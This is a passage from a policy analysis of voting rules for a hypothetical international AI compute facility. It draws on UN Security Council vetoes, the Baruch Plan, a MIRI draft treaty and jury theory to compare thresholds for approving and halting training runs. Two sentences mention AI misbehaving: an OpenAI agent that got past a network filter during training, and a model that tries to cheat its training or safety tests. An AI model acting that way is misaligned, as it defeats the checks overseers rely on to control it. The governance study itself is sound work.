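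Partners who fear the run will want more for their votes. Suppose the expected harm or trouble at home from the run is 1 unit for the first partner, 2 for the second, and so on up to 8 for the eighth. If A needs only five of their votes, it buys the five cheapest and pays at most 30 units, because none of the five can charge more than the 6 units at which the sixth partner would sell. Under unanimity, A must pay all eight at least enough to offset these losses, 36 units in total, and each can try to get some of the 54 units that remain.

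A pays less under the majority rule partly because it can ignore the partners whose costs are 6, 7 and 8. If these costs reflect danger, A has bought approval from the states that were least worried.

Four partners could agree to act as a single veto-holder, since four refusals defeat a proposal. But A needs to win over only one of them, which it can do by offering that partner slightly more than it expects from the deal with the others. The other three then get nothing. Such a group can hold together on a matter of principle, but it will struggle if its members only want money.

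Delay costs A more than E. Suppose the facility's chips cost $48 billion and lose their value evenly over four years. Each idle month then costs the partners $1 billion, of which A loses $400 million and E, with a 4% share, loses $40 million. Unanimity gives small partners leverage far out of proportion to their stake because they lose less by waiting.

Economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model quantifies this. Two sides take turns making offers, and each loses a fixed fraction of the deal's value to it with each round of delay. In the 90-unit example, if there is one offer a month and the eight other partners go first, the amount E receives depends on which side loses value faster.

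| Value lost per month by the other partners | Value lost per month by E | E's price, out of 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 82 |
| 10% | 10% | 43 |
| 1% | 10% | 7 |

In the model the sides settle at once, because each knows how long the other can hold out. Real bargainers misjudge this, which is one reason they end up waiting. A state with a secret programme of its own would lose nothing by waiting, and every month of delay would help it catch up. It might therefore refuse any offer the others were willing to make and tell them it was worried about safety.

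### Hungary and the December 2023 summit

Payments for consent are also hard to prove. In December 2023, EU leaders had to decide whether to open membership talks with Ukraine and whether to give it €50 billion over four years. Both decisions needed the consent of all 27 members, and Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orbán, opposed them. The European Commission was then withholding about €30 billion of EU funds from Hungary, mainly over corruption and the independence of its courts.

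On 13 December, the day before the summit, the Commission released up to €10.2 billion of that money. On the 14th, Orbán left the room while the other 26 leaders agreed to open the talks. He then blocked the €50 billion.

The Commission denied any connection. It said that the court reforms Hungary had passed that May met conditions the Commission had set in advance. Many members of the European Parliament didn't believe this, and in March 2024 the Parliament sued the Commission, arguing that Hungary hadn't met the conditions. Orbán's comments made the denial harder to accept. On the morning of 15 December, during the summit, he told Hungarian radio that the dispute over the EU budget was a good opportunity for Hungary to demand all the money it was owed.

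The timing is suspicious, but it doesn't settle whether the Commission paid for Orbán's absence, since the release would have been lawful and due anyway if the reforms were adequate. The same uncertainty would make a ban on buying votes almost useless in a compute facility. A partner that dropped its objection a day after receiving a trade concession could always say that the panel's latest report had reassured it.

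What happened next fits the bargaining model better. A veto is worth a lot less when the others can do the same thing another way, and the other 26 members had made clear that they could raise the €50 billion without Hungary if they had to, although they could not have opened membership talks without it. Orbán gave up his veto on the money on 1 February 2024 and got little more than a yearly debate on the programme's progress.

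Leaving the room also helped Orbán. EU leaders decide by consensus, so an absent or silent leader doesn't block a decision, and he could tell voters that he had never supported the talks. If the rule had required a yes from every leader, he would have had to give way in public or stop the decision. Consensus makes it easier to drop an objection, which is convenient if the objection is a bargaining position but dangerous if the partner has good technical reasons and gives in to pressure.

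### Paralysis in Geneva and Vienna

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, is an extreme case of deadlock. It decides everything by consensus, including what to discuss, and must adopt a new programme of work every year. In 1996 it negotiated its last treaty text, a ban on nuclear tests, but India blocked it at the final stage. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

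The Conference hasn't negotiated a treaty in the thirty years since. In May 2009 it agreed on a programme that included talks on banning the production of material for nuclear weapons. Pakistan blocked the talks because a ban on new production would have left India with the larger stockpile. The programme expired at the end of that year's session, so the members had to agree on a new one in 2010, and Pakistan refused.

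Pakistan had a plain security reason to say no, so it doesn't seem to have been a holdout in the usual sense. Any rule that accommodated that reason would have had the same result. The design fault was that the veto applied even to starting talks. If an AI council needed unanimity to open an inquiry into a suspicious workload, the state running that workload could block the inquiry.

The Wassenaar Arrangement is more closely related to compute than ITER is. Its 42 members keep shared lists of weapons and sensitive technologies, including some chips, whose export they should control. Changes to the lists require consensus, and Western officials say that Russia, a member, has blocked most significant additions since 2022. The meetings are confidential, so outsiders can't check exactly what Russia refused or why.

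The old lists stayed in force but gradually fell behind the technology, and members that wanted stricter controls adopted them outside the Arrangement. In 2024 the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands introduced similar controls on quantum computers and advanced chip-making, and in 2025 the EU added items to its own list that the Arrangement had failed to adopt. If a shared facility needed consensus to update its list of dangerous abilities, the list would probably go out of date in the same way, and worried partners would go back to writing their own rules. The damage from a deadlock therefore depends on which rules stay in force while it lasts.

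### What unanimity buys

Even so, unanimity may be the only rule under which some states would join. A partner like E can cap its losses in advance, because nothing can happen in the facility without its consent. Under majority rule, it has to guess how the others will vote over decades. Forethought's overview notes that the earliest international organisations used unanimity because people thought imposing a decision on a state violated its sovereignty. Technical unions moved to majority voting in the nineteenth century, when their powers were narrow enough for governments to risk being outvoted. Power over frontier AI isn't narrow, and Forethought finds that organisations still reserve their strictest voting rules for money, security and treaty amendments.

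ITER supports the point about joining. China, Russia, India and the United States all signed, and none has left, although since 2017 the treaty has allowed every member except the host to withdraw. The other proposals for AI mostly assume a group of American allies. If a compute facility had to include China as a partner, ITER's membership would be a better guide than Intelsat's.

States may also comply more readily with decisions they accepted. The ITER Organization said in 2024 that all seven members were still meeting their commitments despite the war. That is the organisation's own account, and the members also had other reasons to keep paying, since each gets the technology and would still owe its full share of the construction costs if it withdrew. Unanimity in the Council also doesn't bind national parliaments. Physics Today's *Turmoil at ITER continues* reported in 2014 that Senator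 Dianne Feinstein, who chaired the subcommittee responsible, had threatened to cut $150 million of American funding.

The best argument for a veto is that it would protect partners from exploitation. In the ESA example, F, G, H and I could not block a dangerous run, and the technical panel had to set their compensation. With a veto, each could refuse until the participants paid enough to cover its own estimate of the danger, and the run would not happen unless they met everyone's price.

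This depends on each state honestly reporting the losses it expects. E could claim to expect a loss of 60 when it expects only 5, and nobody could prove otherwise. The same right to refuse that protects states from exploitation also lets them hold out for better terms.

Unanimity also lets honest mistakes block safe runs. With the error rates used earlier, a facility with ITER's seven members would refuse 52% of them. ITER's members can tolerate slow decisions because fusion power has been decades away throughout the project. If the computing used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, a facility delayed by four years would be 625 times too small.

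A partner whose runs were repeatedly vetoed would be tempted to leave and train alone. ITER's host can't withdraw, and the other members couldn't withdraw for the first ten years. An AI treaty could have similar terms, but a host with its own chip industry could break them. The veto would then protect the other partners only from runs inside the shared facility.

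## Reserving a veto for named states: the UN Security Council

Every ITER member holds a veto over the largest decisions, but the founders of the United Nations gave a veto to only five states. A compute facility could likewise limit the veto to its host and the host's main rival, for example. This might satisfy the states that could build a frontier model alone, and small partners couldn't each block a decision to get a payment.

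### Nine votes and five vetoes

The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions can bind every UN member. It has fifteen members with one vote each. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States are permanent members. The General Assembly, where all UN members vote, elects the other ten for two-year terms.

Article 27 of the current UN Charter requires nine votes from any Council members for a procedural decision. Other decisions also need nine votes, "including the concurring votes of the permanent members". A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on how to settle it peacefully.

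Under a literal reading of Article 27, a permanent member that abstains hasn't concurred. But the Council has long treated only a vote against as a veto, so a permanent member can let a resolution pass without supporting it. An early United Nations study of the article has a section on permanent members that abstained for reasons other than being party to a dispute, and the International Court of Justice accepted the practice in 1971.

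Seven of the ten elected members can also block any decision by withholding their votes. A decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, so the five permanent members need support from at least four elected ones. Until 1965, when an amendment to the UN Charter took effect, the Council had eleven members and needed seven votes. Forethought notes that the permanent members insisted on the veto and everyone else insisted on the supermajority.

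That protection is weak for any single elected member. Suppose members join a coalition one by one. The Shapley–Shubik index, a standard measure of voting power, is the share of all possible joining orders in which a given member turns a losing coalition into a winning one. That share is 19.6% for a permanent member and 0.19% for an elected member.

The exemption for procedural matters depends on who decides what is procedural. In 1945 the governments sponsoring the UN's founding conference declared that this question was also subject to the veto. A permanent member could therefore veto twice, first to classify a matter as substantive and then to defeat it, and the Soviet Union did so in the 1940s. A compute treaty shouldn't let a state with a veto decide when the veto applies.

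*Living with the Veto* (2026), by the research organisation Security Council Report, explains why the other states accepted these terms. In the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of the council could block action, which had led to gridlock. The League had also suffered because the United States never joined. The great powers expected their own troops to enforce the new body's decisions and refused to be committed without their consent. When smaller states objected, the American senator Tom Connally told their delegates they could go home and report that they had torn up the Charter, and he tore up his copy of the draft.

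States able to build frontier AI alone could make the same threat to a compute facility, but the drafters should be careful about naming them in the treaty. Every permanent member must ratify a change to the UN veto, so France and Britain still have their vetoes, although neither has used one since December 1989. The ranking of states in AI could change much faster. The treaty could instead tie the veto to a measurable fact, such as a share of the world's advanced chips, or make it expire unless the partners renew it.

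### How states have used it

*Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026), a tally on the website of the handbook *The Procedure of the UN Security Council*, counts 320 vetoes up to 7 April 2026.

| State | All vetoes | Against applicants for UN membership | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union/Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
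| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

On 17 September, Russia and China vetoed an American draft on monitoring sanctions against Iran, which had 11 votes in favour (Massoud, 2026, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran*). On 30 October, Russia vetoed an American draft on Western Sahara. Adding these vetoes to the count brings the totals to at least 158 for Russia and 23 for China.

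The Procedure of the UN Security Council recommends adjusting veto totals, because 60 of the vetoes only kept applicants out of the UN. The totals also omit draft resolutions that sponsors dropped because they expected to lose, so they understate the veto's effect.

States often use vetoes to protect other states. According to Security Council Report, the United States has most often used its veto to block decisions that it thought would harm Israel. Since 2011, vetoes have blocked 18 drafts on Syria. Russia vetoed all of them, and China joined it on ten. In a shared compute facility, a veto-holder could similarly protect the runs of a small allied partner.

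### What the 2022 rule changed

In April 2022, two months after Russia invaded Ukraine, the General Assembly agreed by consensus that its president must call a debate within ten working days of any veto, unless the Assembly is already holding an emergency session on the same subject. The state that cast the veto may speak first. It doesn't have to explain its veto, but Security Council Report found that every state that had cast one chose to speak.

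Its table lists 13 such meetings up to the end of 2025, on subjects from North Korea to Sudan. More followed in 2026. The Assembly met on 1 October to discuss September's veto on monitoring the Iran sanctions (Global Issues, *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran*, 2026), ten working days after the vote. It debated the Western Sahara veto on 10 November.

The rule gives states a regular occasion to criticise a veto in public. It doesn't let them undo one, as The Rio Times' *Russia Faces UN Assembly Over Sahara Veto* points out. There is some evidence that pressure helps. After Russia vetoed a draft on aid deliveries to Syria in July 2022, the Council soon agreed on another text, and Denmark's representative thought the united voice of the ten elected members might have contributed. But she was describing pressure inside the Council, which could have existed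 without the rule.

Permanent members vetoed seven draft resolutions in 2024, the most since 1986. Wars in Gaza and Ukraine gave them more to disagree about, so the increase doesn't show that the requirement to debate each veto failed. Still, it is hard to argue that this requirement deters a state with a strong interest at stake.

A similar duty would be easy to add to a compute treaty, and it might discourage a partner from refusing runs for petty reasons. It would do little good if a veto kept a dangerous run going, because the run could finish or someone could copy the weights within ten working days.

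### Starting a run and stopping one

A Security Council veto prevents the Council from acting, so events continue as if it had never voted. Vetoing a resolution to send troops means no troops go, and vetoing a demand to end a war means the war continues without that demand.

In a compute facility, a veto can prevent a run from starting when partners vote on approval, or keep a job running when they vote on whether to halt it. A state worried about dangerous AI should therefore want a veto over approval, and it should be very reluctant to let anyone else have a veto over halting.

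Suppose the nine-partner facility adopts a smaller version of the Security Council's rule, in which six partners must agree, including A and B. The table uses the invented error rates from earlier and assumes that partners judge a run no better after it starts than before. Each partner therefore votes to approve a dangerous run four times in ten, and to stop one six times in ten.

| Votes needed | Dangerous runs approved | Safe runs refused | Dangerous runs stopped by a later vote |
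|---|---|---|---|
| Six of nine | 9.9% | 0.8% | 48% |
| Six of nine, including A and B | 4.6% | 19.2% | 26% |
| Seven of nine | 2.5% | 5.3% | 23% |

Giving A and B a veto halves the number of dangerous runs that start, but it also nearly halves the chance of stopping one that has started. The real chance of stopping a run should be higher, because partners would probably have better evidence halfway through, but the veto would still make it harder to stop.

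The table also shows that reserved vetoes are a poor way to detect danger if all partners judge equally well. A rule requiring any seven votes approves fewer dangerous runs than one requiring A and B's consent, and it refuses far fewer safe ones. The two rules perform more similarly if A and B have the best experts. If A and B approve 98% of safe runs and only 10% of dangerous ones, the veto rule approves 0.3% of dangerous runs and refuses 4.2% of safe ones, compared with 0.6% and 3.1% under the seven-vote rule. The case for reserved vetoes therefore depends on A and B knowing more than the others, or refusing to join without a veto.

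A veto over approval isn't always the safe choice. If the facility is serving a model with a serious flaw, fixing it may require a short training run. A partner that vetoes the run keeps the flawed model in use.

A Security Council veto can end something already running if continuing it requires a vote. The mandate of the UN mission in Western Sahara was due to expire on 31 October 2026. Russia vetoed an American draft backing Moroccan sovereignty over the territory. A Russian draft extending the mission for a year then got only three votes, according to Boston 25 News' *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*. Both drafts would have kept some mission in place into 2027, but neither passed, and local reports said that staff began winding it down the next day. In the General Assembly debate, the European Union's ambassador complained of an abrupt end and a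 hasty withdrawal, as Le Site Info's *Sahara marocain* (2026) reported.

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran used this effect on purpose. The Council lifted its sanctions, and the negotiators wanted to be able to restore them if Iran cheated. Under the resolution, the sanctions would return 30 days after a party to the deal complained, unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Britain, France or the United States could veto such a resolution, and Russia and China could not use a veto to stop the sanctions from returning. European governments triggered this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on paper a month later.

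Russia and China deny that the snapback of sanctions on Iran was valid, arguing that the resolution expired on 18 October 2025 (JNS, *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*). In September 2026 they vetoed the panel of experts that would have monitored compliance, which they could do because renewing the panel still required an ordinary vote. The American ambassador said that Washington would set up a panel of its own. A drafter who wants to keep vetoes from blocking a decision to halt a run therefore has to protect the inspectors' mandate and budget from vetoes as well.

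### The Baruch Plan

In 1946, when only the United States had atomic weapons, states negotiating international control of atomic energy argued over whether to allow a veto on enforcement. That March, an American report overseen by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal proposed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous atomic plant. President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present a version of the plan to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, which consisted of the Security Council's members plus Canada.

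On 14 June 1946, Baruch added the condition that no state could use its veto to protect itself, or anyone else, from punishment for breaking the atomic agreement. He argued that a promise without a penalty was worthless, and that a violator with a veto could block its own punishment. The great powers would give up the veto only on this subject, and by voluntary agreement. The United States would hand over its knowledge and dispose of its bombs in stages, once the control system worked.

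The Soviet representative, Andrei Gromyko, answered five days later with a proposal to ban atomic weapons first and destroy existing ones within three months. He defended the veto as a foundation of the UN that no treaty should undermine. The Soviet Union also had a practical reason to keep the veto, since most members of both the Commission and the Security Council sided with the Americans and it could expect to lose every vote about itself. Meanwhile, the United States would keep its bombs while the controls came into force.

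Some Americans also disliked Baruch's condition. Acheson thought it added nothing to the treaty and would probably ruin any chance of Soviet agreement. If a great power broke the agreement, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, and a voting rule couldn't settle that for them. The American delegation itself noted in July that a grave enough violation might justify self-defence, which needs no vote under the Charter.

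In December, the Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, conceded that the veto wouldn't apply to the daily work of inspectors. That left a dispute over whether the veto would apply to punishment. Baruch insisted on a vote, and on 30 December the Commission adopted his plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining.

The plan then needed the Security Council's approval, and there the veto did apply. In June 1948, a resolution approving the Commission's work got nine of eleven votes but failed because the Soviet Union voted against it. The Soviets tested their own bomb in August 1949, and the General Assembly dissolved the Commission in 1952.

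An agreement without the veto clause would probably have failed too. Stalin had a bomb programme under way and didn't want foreign inspectors, and the Americans didn't want to give up their weapons before inspections had been shown to work. But the clause gave both governments a matter of principle to fight over, even though the penalty it concerned might never have worked.

A compute facility can avoid part of this dispute by separating the power to halt a run from the power to punish a state. If the partners control the machines, they can stop the chips without sanctions or an army. A government may be more willing to let others switch off one of its jobs than to let them punish it without its consent. If only one government has the technology, though, its partners may suspect, as the Soviets did, that it is asking them to give up their veto while it keeps its lead.

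### A draft treaty with two vetoes

In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which argues that building AI far beyond human ability would probably cause human extinction, published a full treaty text. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would stop dangerous training everywhere, while existing data centres continue under inspection. It doesn't propose a shared facility, but it describes powers to approve, pause and veto runs in enough detail to test them.

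It bans any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a thousandth of the approval threshold in Forethought's treaty. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need permission, and smaller ones don't. A technical body under a Director-General administers the rules. An Executive Council oversees that body, starting with only the United States and China as members, though it may grow. The Council decides by consensus, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions.

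| Decision | Who takes it | What one Council member's veto does |
|---|---|---|
| Start a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing | The run doesn't start |
| Exempt a particular activity from the ban | Technical body | The ban still applies |
| Pause a run that shows worrying abilities | Technical body | The run continues |
| Tighten a threshold urgently | Director-General, for 30 days | The old threshold returns |
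| Appoint or recall the Director-General | Executive Council | Nothing changes |

The first two vetoes protect against danger. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would each have to approve a run before it starts, and they could demand changes to it. Two rivals checking each other's runs may also judge more independently than a group of allies would.

On a plain reading, the Council members' veto extends to pauses, which is a mistake. The technical body may pause a run until it considers the run safe, but the veto covers its decisions in general, and the article on training doesn't exempt pauses. The United States or China could therefore cancel a pause on its own run or an ally's and let the run continue without breaking the treaty. The researchers' commentary presents the veto as a check on a body that has to act fast, which makes sense for new restrictions on everyone but much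 less for an emergency stop. One extra sentence in the treaty could exempt pauses, or at least bar a state from vetoing a pause on its own run.

Urgent changes are better protected from vetoes. The Director-General can immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the size of chip cluster that needs monitoring, or the limits on research if waiting would be a security risk. These changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. Vetoes apparently can't undo them sooner, so both governments have a month to look at the evidence while the new rule is in force.

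If a change lapses on the thirty-first day, the danger depends on which threshold it had lowered. Suppose somebody finds a training method that makes a run of 5×10²³ FLOP dangerous, and the Director-General lowers the ban to 10²³. If China refuses to extend the change, such runs become legal again, but the American inspectors can still refuse each one. Now suppose the danger begins at 5×10²¹ FLOP, and the Director-General lowers the monitoring threshold to 10²¹. When that change lapses, runs of this size need no permission. One government's refusal to extend it would then let anyone do them, including states and companies that neither China nor the United States watches closely.

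Article III doesn't stop the Director-General from reissuing the same change the next day. That might be a useful loophole, but the Director-General needs both governments' support for reappointment after four years. In the UN's choice of its next Secretary-General, any permanent member can veto a candidate, and two voted against the frontrunner, Rebeca Grynspan, in a November 2026 poll, according to The Times of Israel's *Emirati UN chief candidate Nusseibeh said to draw just one objection* (2026). A Director-General who hopes for a second term will likewise hesitate to offend Washington or Beijing. A single longer term would reduce this pressure, and one government couldn't end it early because recall also needs consensus.

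### What the other states get

Scher and colleagues start with two vetoes because each additional veto makes the agreement harder to change. They expect other states to follow once they understand the danger, with benefits such as security and access to AI infrastructure as incentives, and sanctions if necessary.

A state that joins without a Council seat can own large numbers of AI chips under supervision, which the treaty denies to states that stay out. It also gets some assurance that its neighbours aren't secretly building something dangerous. It pays nothing towards the regular budget, which the Council's members cover. The Council may invite it to join debates and may show it sensitive information, but it can't vote. A state with no prospect of training a frontier model gives up little in return.

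A state with a serious AI industry gives up more. American and Chinese inspectors could each refuse a mid-sized run in France or India, while the French and Indian governments would have no say over runs in America or China. Such states would probably demand a veto too. With the invented error rates, two veto-holders would together refuse 19% of safe runs, and five would refuse 41%.

The states without a veto also have no protection if the two veto-holders, the United States and China, act together. If both wanted a larger model, they could agree to raise the thresholds while the rest of the world remained under inspection. The exemptions create a similar risk, because they can cover safety tests and other activities that the Director-General considers safe, even above the ban threshold.

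The Security Council's founders dealt with this by also requiring votes from elected members. The facility's rule of six votes including A and B's has the same effect, since A and B need four of the other seven partners, and any four of those seven can block a decision. A drafter could add a similar requirement to the MIRI treaty for decisions that loosen a limit, such as the consent of half the other parties. Decisions that tighten a limit could stay with the Council and the Director-General, so the extra votes wouldn't delay an emergency response.

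### Recusal

The UN Charter already has a rule against judging one's own case, which requires a party to a dispute to abstain. States followed it at first. Security Council Report counts eight such abstentions between 1946 and 1951, four of them by India, but cites a scholar who found 16 failures to abstain between 1952 and 1990. One of the few later cases of compliance came in 1960, when Argentina didn't vote on a resolution about Israel's abduction of the Nazi fugitive Adolf Eichmann from its territory.

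In March 2014, Russia vetoed a draft that declared the coming referendum in Crimea invalid and called for a peaceful settlement of the dispute. *Vote on Ukraine/Crimea in context of Article 27(3)* (Sievers and Daws, 2017) reports that no Council member claimed at the meeting that Russia had to abstain. Australia and Ukraine raised the abstention rule later that year, without effect.

The duty to abstain covers resolutions on settling a dispute peacefully but not those on sanctions or force, where a self-interested veto matters most. It also depends on Council members to say that a state is a party to the dispute. A permanent member accused of this will deny it, and the other permanent members may prefer not to insist because they could face the same accusation later.

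A compute facility could do better because it can use the application for a run to identify who has an interest in it. A state would lose its vote on a run if it proposed the run, if one of its companies would train the model, or if it would receive the finished weights. No partner could vote on whether it had to step aside. The operator would apply these tests automatically, and the technical panel would settle disputes within days.

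The approval threshold has to change when a partner is recused from voting on its own run. Suppose the nine-partner facility normally needs 67 of 100 votes, and A, which holds 40, proposes a run. The other partners have only 60 votes, so A could never win approval under the normal threshold. If the rule becomes two thirds of the remaining votes, A needs 40 of those 60. Without recusal, it would have needed only 27, which B and two small partners could supply. For a run that E proposes, recusal raises the requirement only from 63 to 64 of the others' 96 votes, and A keeps its veto. Recusal under weighted voting therefore mostly restrains the largest partner.

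Recusal matters even more when partners vote on halting a run. A partner that has spent billions on a run and hopes to gain more from it is the least likely to admit that the run has gone wrong. If recused, A could still present its evidence, since its engineers know the run best, but it couldn't veto a halt that the others supported. The Charter also sets a precedent for this by letting states outside the Council take part without a vote in debates about their own disputes.

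Recusal fails if the facility trains one model for everybody, because all nine partners would have an interest in the run and none could vote. The rule could cover only partners that would get more from the run than their usual share, but the host's companies might build every model, as American ones would under Forethought's plan, and the host would then be recused every time. A government that pays for half of the machines won't join if it can never vote on starting a run. It might accept recusal only on votes to halt a run, because it would give up less, and this would still remove the veto that could do the most harm.

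Allies can also get round a recusal rule. If the United States can't veto a pause on its own run, Britain might veto it as a favour, as the permanent members have protected their friends at the UN. Two partners could also promise to approve each other's runs. Automatic tests won't catch either arrangement, so the rule is weak if some other state still holds a veto over halting.

Recusal removes the partner most biased in favour of a run but leaves those biased against it. If B has a competing run, it gains when the council refuses or stops A's. That bias makes dangerous runs less likely, but B could also vote to keep A's safe runs off the machines.

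## Setting one threshold to start a run and another to stop it

Recusal takes away the owner's vote on stopping its run, but the treaty still has to set how many of the other partners must agree to stop it. That number should be lower than the approval threshold, although using the same number for both would be simpler. If six of nine partners must agree to start a run, fewer than six should be enough to stop it, because partners know more during a run than before it and lose less by pausing a run than by refusing it.

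Before a run starts, partners have a plan and a forecast. Once it is under way, the panel can test the partly trained model and read logs of its actions. One of OpenAI's agents got past a network filter during training, which is how OpenAI found out in September that it could.

A halt is also easier to reverse than the harm from a missed danger, because the operator can save the weights, stop the job and continue from the same point later. In the hypothetical facility with $48 billion of chips, two idle weeks cost about $0.5 billion, or less if other jobs use the chips.

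This argument is weaker for a finished model that people already use. Shutting it down ends their access at once, which can itself cause harm if hospitals or power companies rely on it. For those workloads, the treaty could let the operator move users to an older model instead of ending the service.

### How many objections it should take

Suppose nine partners judge a run separately after seeing the mid-run tests. Each objects to a dangerous run with probability 0.7 and to a safe one with probability 0.1. The earlier examples used 0.6 for dangerous runs, so this example assumes slightly better evidence. In the last column, one of the nine partners objects to every run.

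| Objections needed to stop | Dangerous runs stopped | Safe runs stopped | Safe runs stopped if one partner always objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.998% | 61.3% | 100% |
| 2 | 99.96% | 22.5% | 57.0% |
| 3 | 99.6% | 5.3% | 18.7% |
| 4 | 97.5% | 0.8% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 90.1% | 0.09% | 0.5% |
| 6 | 73.0% | 0.006% | 0.04% |

Requiring six objections to stop a run, the same number of votes needed to approve one, would let more than a quarter of dangerous runs continue. A threshold of three or four would stop nearly all dangerous runs and rarely stop a safe one. With a threshold of one, a single hostile partner could close the facility.

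The best threshold for halting a run depends on how bad it would be to miss a dangerous one. Suppose one run in a hundred is dangerous and each needless halt costs $0.5 billion. Lowering the threshold from four to three adds about 210 needless halts, or $105 billion, for every extra dangerous run it catches. Lowering it from three to two adds about 4,400 needless halts per extra catch, or $2.2 trillion, and lowering it from two to one adds about 93,000, or $46 trillion. A threshold of three is therefore best if missing a dangerous run would cost between $105 billion and $2.2 trillion.

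Someone who expects a missed danger to kill everyone should want a single objection to stop a run, and the calculation supports that choice if all nine partners are honest. If one partner always objects, however, a threshold of one stops every run, safe or not, and the cost of lowering the threshold from three to two rises to about $15 trillion for each additional dangerous run caught.

### What the study of juries adds

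The Marquis de Condorcet worked out the basic theory of such votes in 1785. If jurors judge independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority of them is right more often than any one juror, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the jury grows. In the example, one partner alone misses 30% of dangerous runs, while a majority vote of nine partners misses 10%.

Condorcet assumed that jurors vote for what they believe. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, modelled jurors who consider when their vote would matter. If a jury of twelve must be unanimous to convict, a juror's vote changes the verdict only when the other eleven vote guilty. A juror who leans towards innocence may conclude that the other eleven can't all be wrong, and vote guilty too. In their model, larger juries make fewer mistakes under every fixed voting rule except unanimity.

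A halt threshold of one creates the same situation, with "continue the run" in place of "convict". If E sees a warning sign, its objection matters only if none of the other eight partners objects, so E should estimate the danger assuming that none does. A partner is three times as likely to see nothing wrong in a safe run as in a dangerous one (0.9 against 0.3). If the other eight object whenever they see a warning sign, their silence multiplies the odds of safety by 3⁸, or 6,561. E's own warning sign divides those odds by only 7. If one run in a hundred is dangerous, the odds that this one is safe are about 93,000 to 1. E would then keep quiet even if it thought a missed danger was 1,000 times as bad as a needless halt.

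The other partners can reason the same way, and if they all kept quiet, their silence would give no information about the run. In the model's equilibrium, where no partner gains by changing its behaviour alone, each partner that sees a warning sign objects about 64% of the time with these numbers. The lowest possible threshold then misses about 0.5% of dangerous runs and stops 45% of safe ones. A threshold of three misses 0.4% and stops 5%, and each partner does best by voting on what it saw.

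Some evidence suggests that people do behave like this. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) describes groups of three or six people who decided by majority or unanimity, with and without discussion. Under unanimity, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even though their own information pointed to innocence. But the groups did better than the theory predicted and convicted fewer innocent defendants under unanimity than under majority rule, so a drafter shouldn't rely on the exact figure of 64%.

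The model also leaves out two features of real juries. Coughlan's *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* adds mistrials, in which a divided jury leads to a new trial instead of an acquittal, and communication before the vote. With either addition, jurors can have good reason to vote honestly, and unanimity can be the best rule.

There is a strong argument for making halts temporary. A partner that can only pause a run is much like a juror who can only cause a mistrial. Its objection leads to a review, so a mistaken objection does limited damage and the partner has less reason to dismiss its own doubts.

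Discussion is less dependable because it helps most when everyone wants the same outcome, and partners may be rivals. Feddersen later said in Chen's *Judging the jury vote* (2002) that requiring unanimity "doesn't promote discussion as well as some people have thought".

### When partners don't judge separately

The table's figures, like the earlier approval figures, assume that partners judge independently. Suppose instead that the tests they all rely on miss the danger in one dangerous run out of ten, so each partner is no more likely to object to that run than to a safe one. A threshold of three then catches 90% of dangerous runs instead of 99.6%, and a threshold of two catches 92%. A threshold of one catches 96%, but most of its gain over the higher thresholds comes from false alarms that happen to fall on dangerous runs. Better tests would help more than any change in the threshold.

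Suppose the nine partners form three alliances of three, and each alliance votes as a bloc. Any one alliance can then reach a threshold of three alone, so the rule stops 27% of safe runs instead of 5%, while still catching 97% of dangerous ones. A threshold of four requires two alliances to object, which lowers false alarms to 3% but catches only 78% of dangerous runs. A drafter who expects stable alliances has to choose between more false alarms and more missed dangerous runs.

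The hardest case for any threshold is a danger that only one partner can see, perhaps because it has a spy or a better laboratory. If the other eight object as rarely as they would to a safe run, a threshold of three objections stops the run 19% of the time. A safe run stops just as often when one partner objects to everything. The votes are the same in both cases, so the others can tell a partner that has found a real danger from a saboteur only by looking at its evidence.

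They may also doubt that evidence. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) notes that if a model tries to cheat its training or safety tests, other states might see an unproven report of this as a trick to make them too cautious. The paper proposes chips that produce verifiable records of what they did. In a shared facility, the operator's logs could serve the same purpose if neither the partner raising the alarm nor the run's owner can alter them.

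Unanimous agreement can also be suspicious. *When consensus acquits* discusses the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which freed a defendant if every judge voted to convict. The standard theory treats each extra vote to convict as more evidence of guilt. But if someone may have captured the court, for example through bribery or threats, a unanimous verdict is expected from captured judges as well as in an obvious case, and even one dissent suggests that the court is still free.

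If all nine partners in a compute council report no concerns about a very large run, but all of them relied on the host's assessment, the panel could run one independent test before the next stage. Nine matching answers based on the same assessment provide about as much evidence as that assessment alone.

### Ways to require several blockers

High approval thresholds often give one large member a veto by accident. Forethought's overview notes that the International Monetary Fund needs 85% of its weighted votes to amend its articles or change members' quotas, and that the United States alone holds enough votes to block either. The European Union has a rule against this kind of veto.

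The EU Council, where national ministers vote on laws, usually passes a law if it is backed by 55% of member states, or 15 out of 27, with at least 65% of the EU's population. Under the rules in the Council of the European Union's *Qualified majority*, blocking a proposal takes at least four states, however many people they represent. Germany, France and Italy have well over 35% of the population between them, so without this minimum the three could block most laws. The Greek Ministry of Justice's *The new voting system in the Council of Ministers* explains that the minimum is meant to stop a very small number of the most populous states from preventing a decision.

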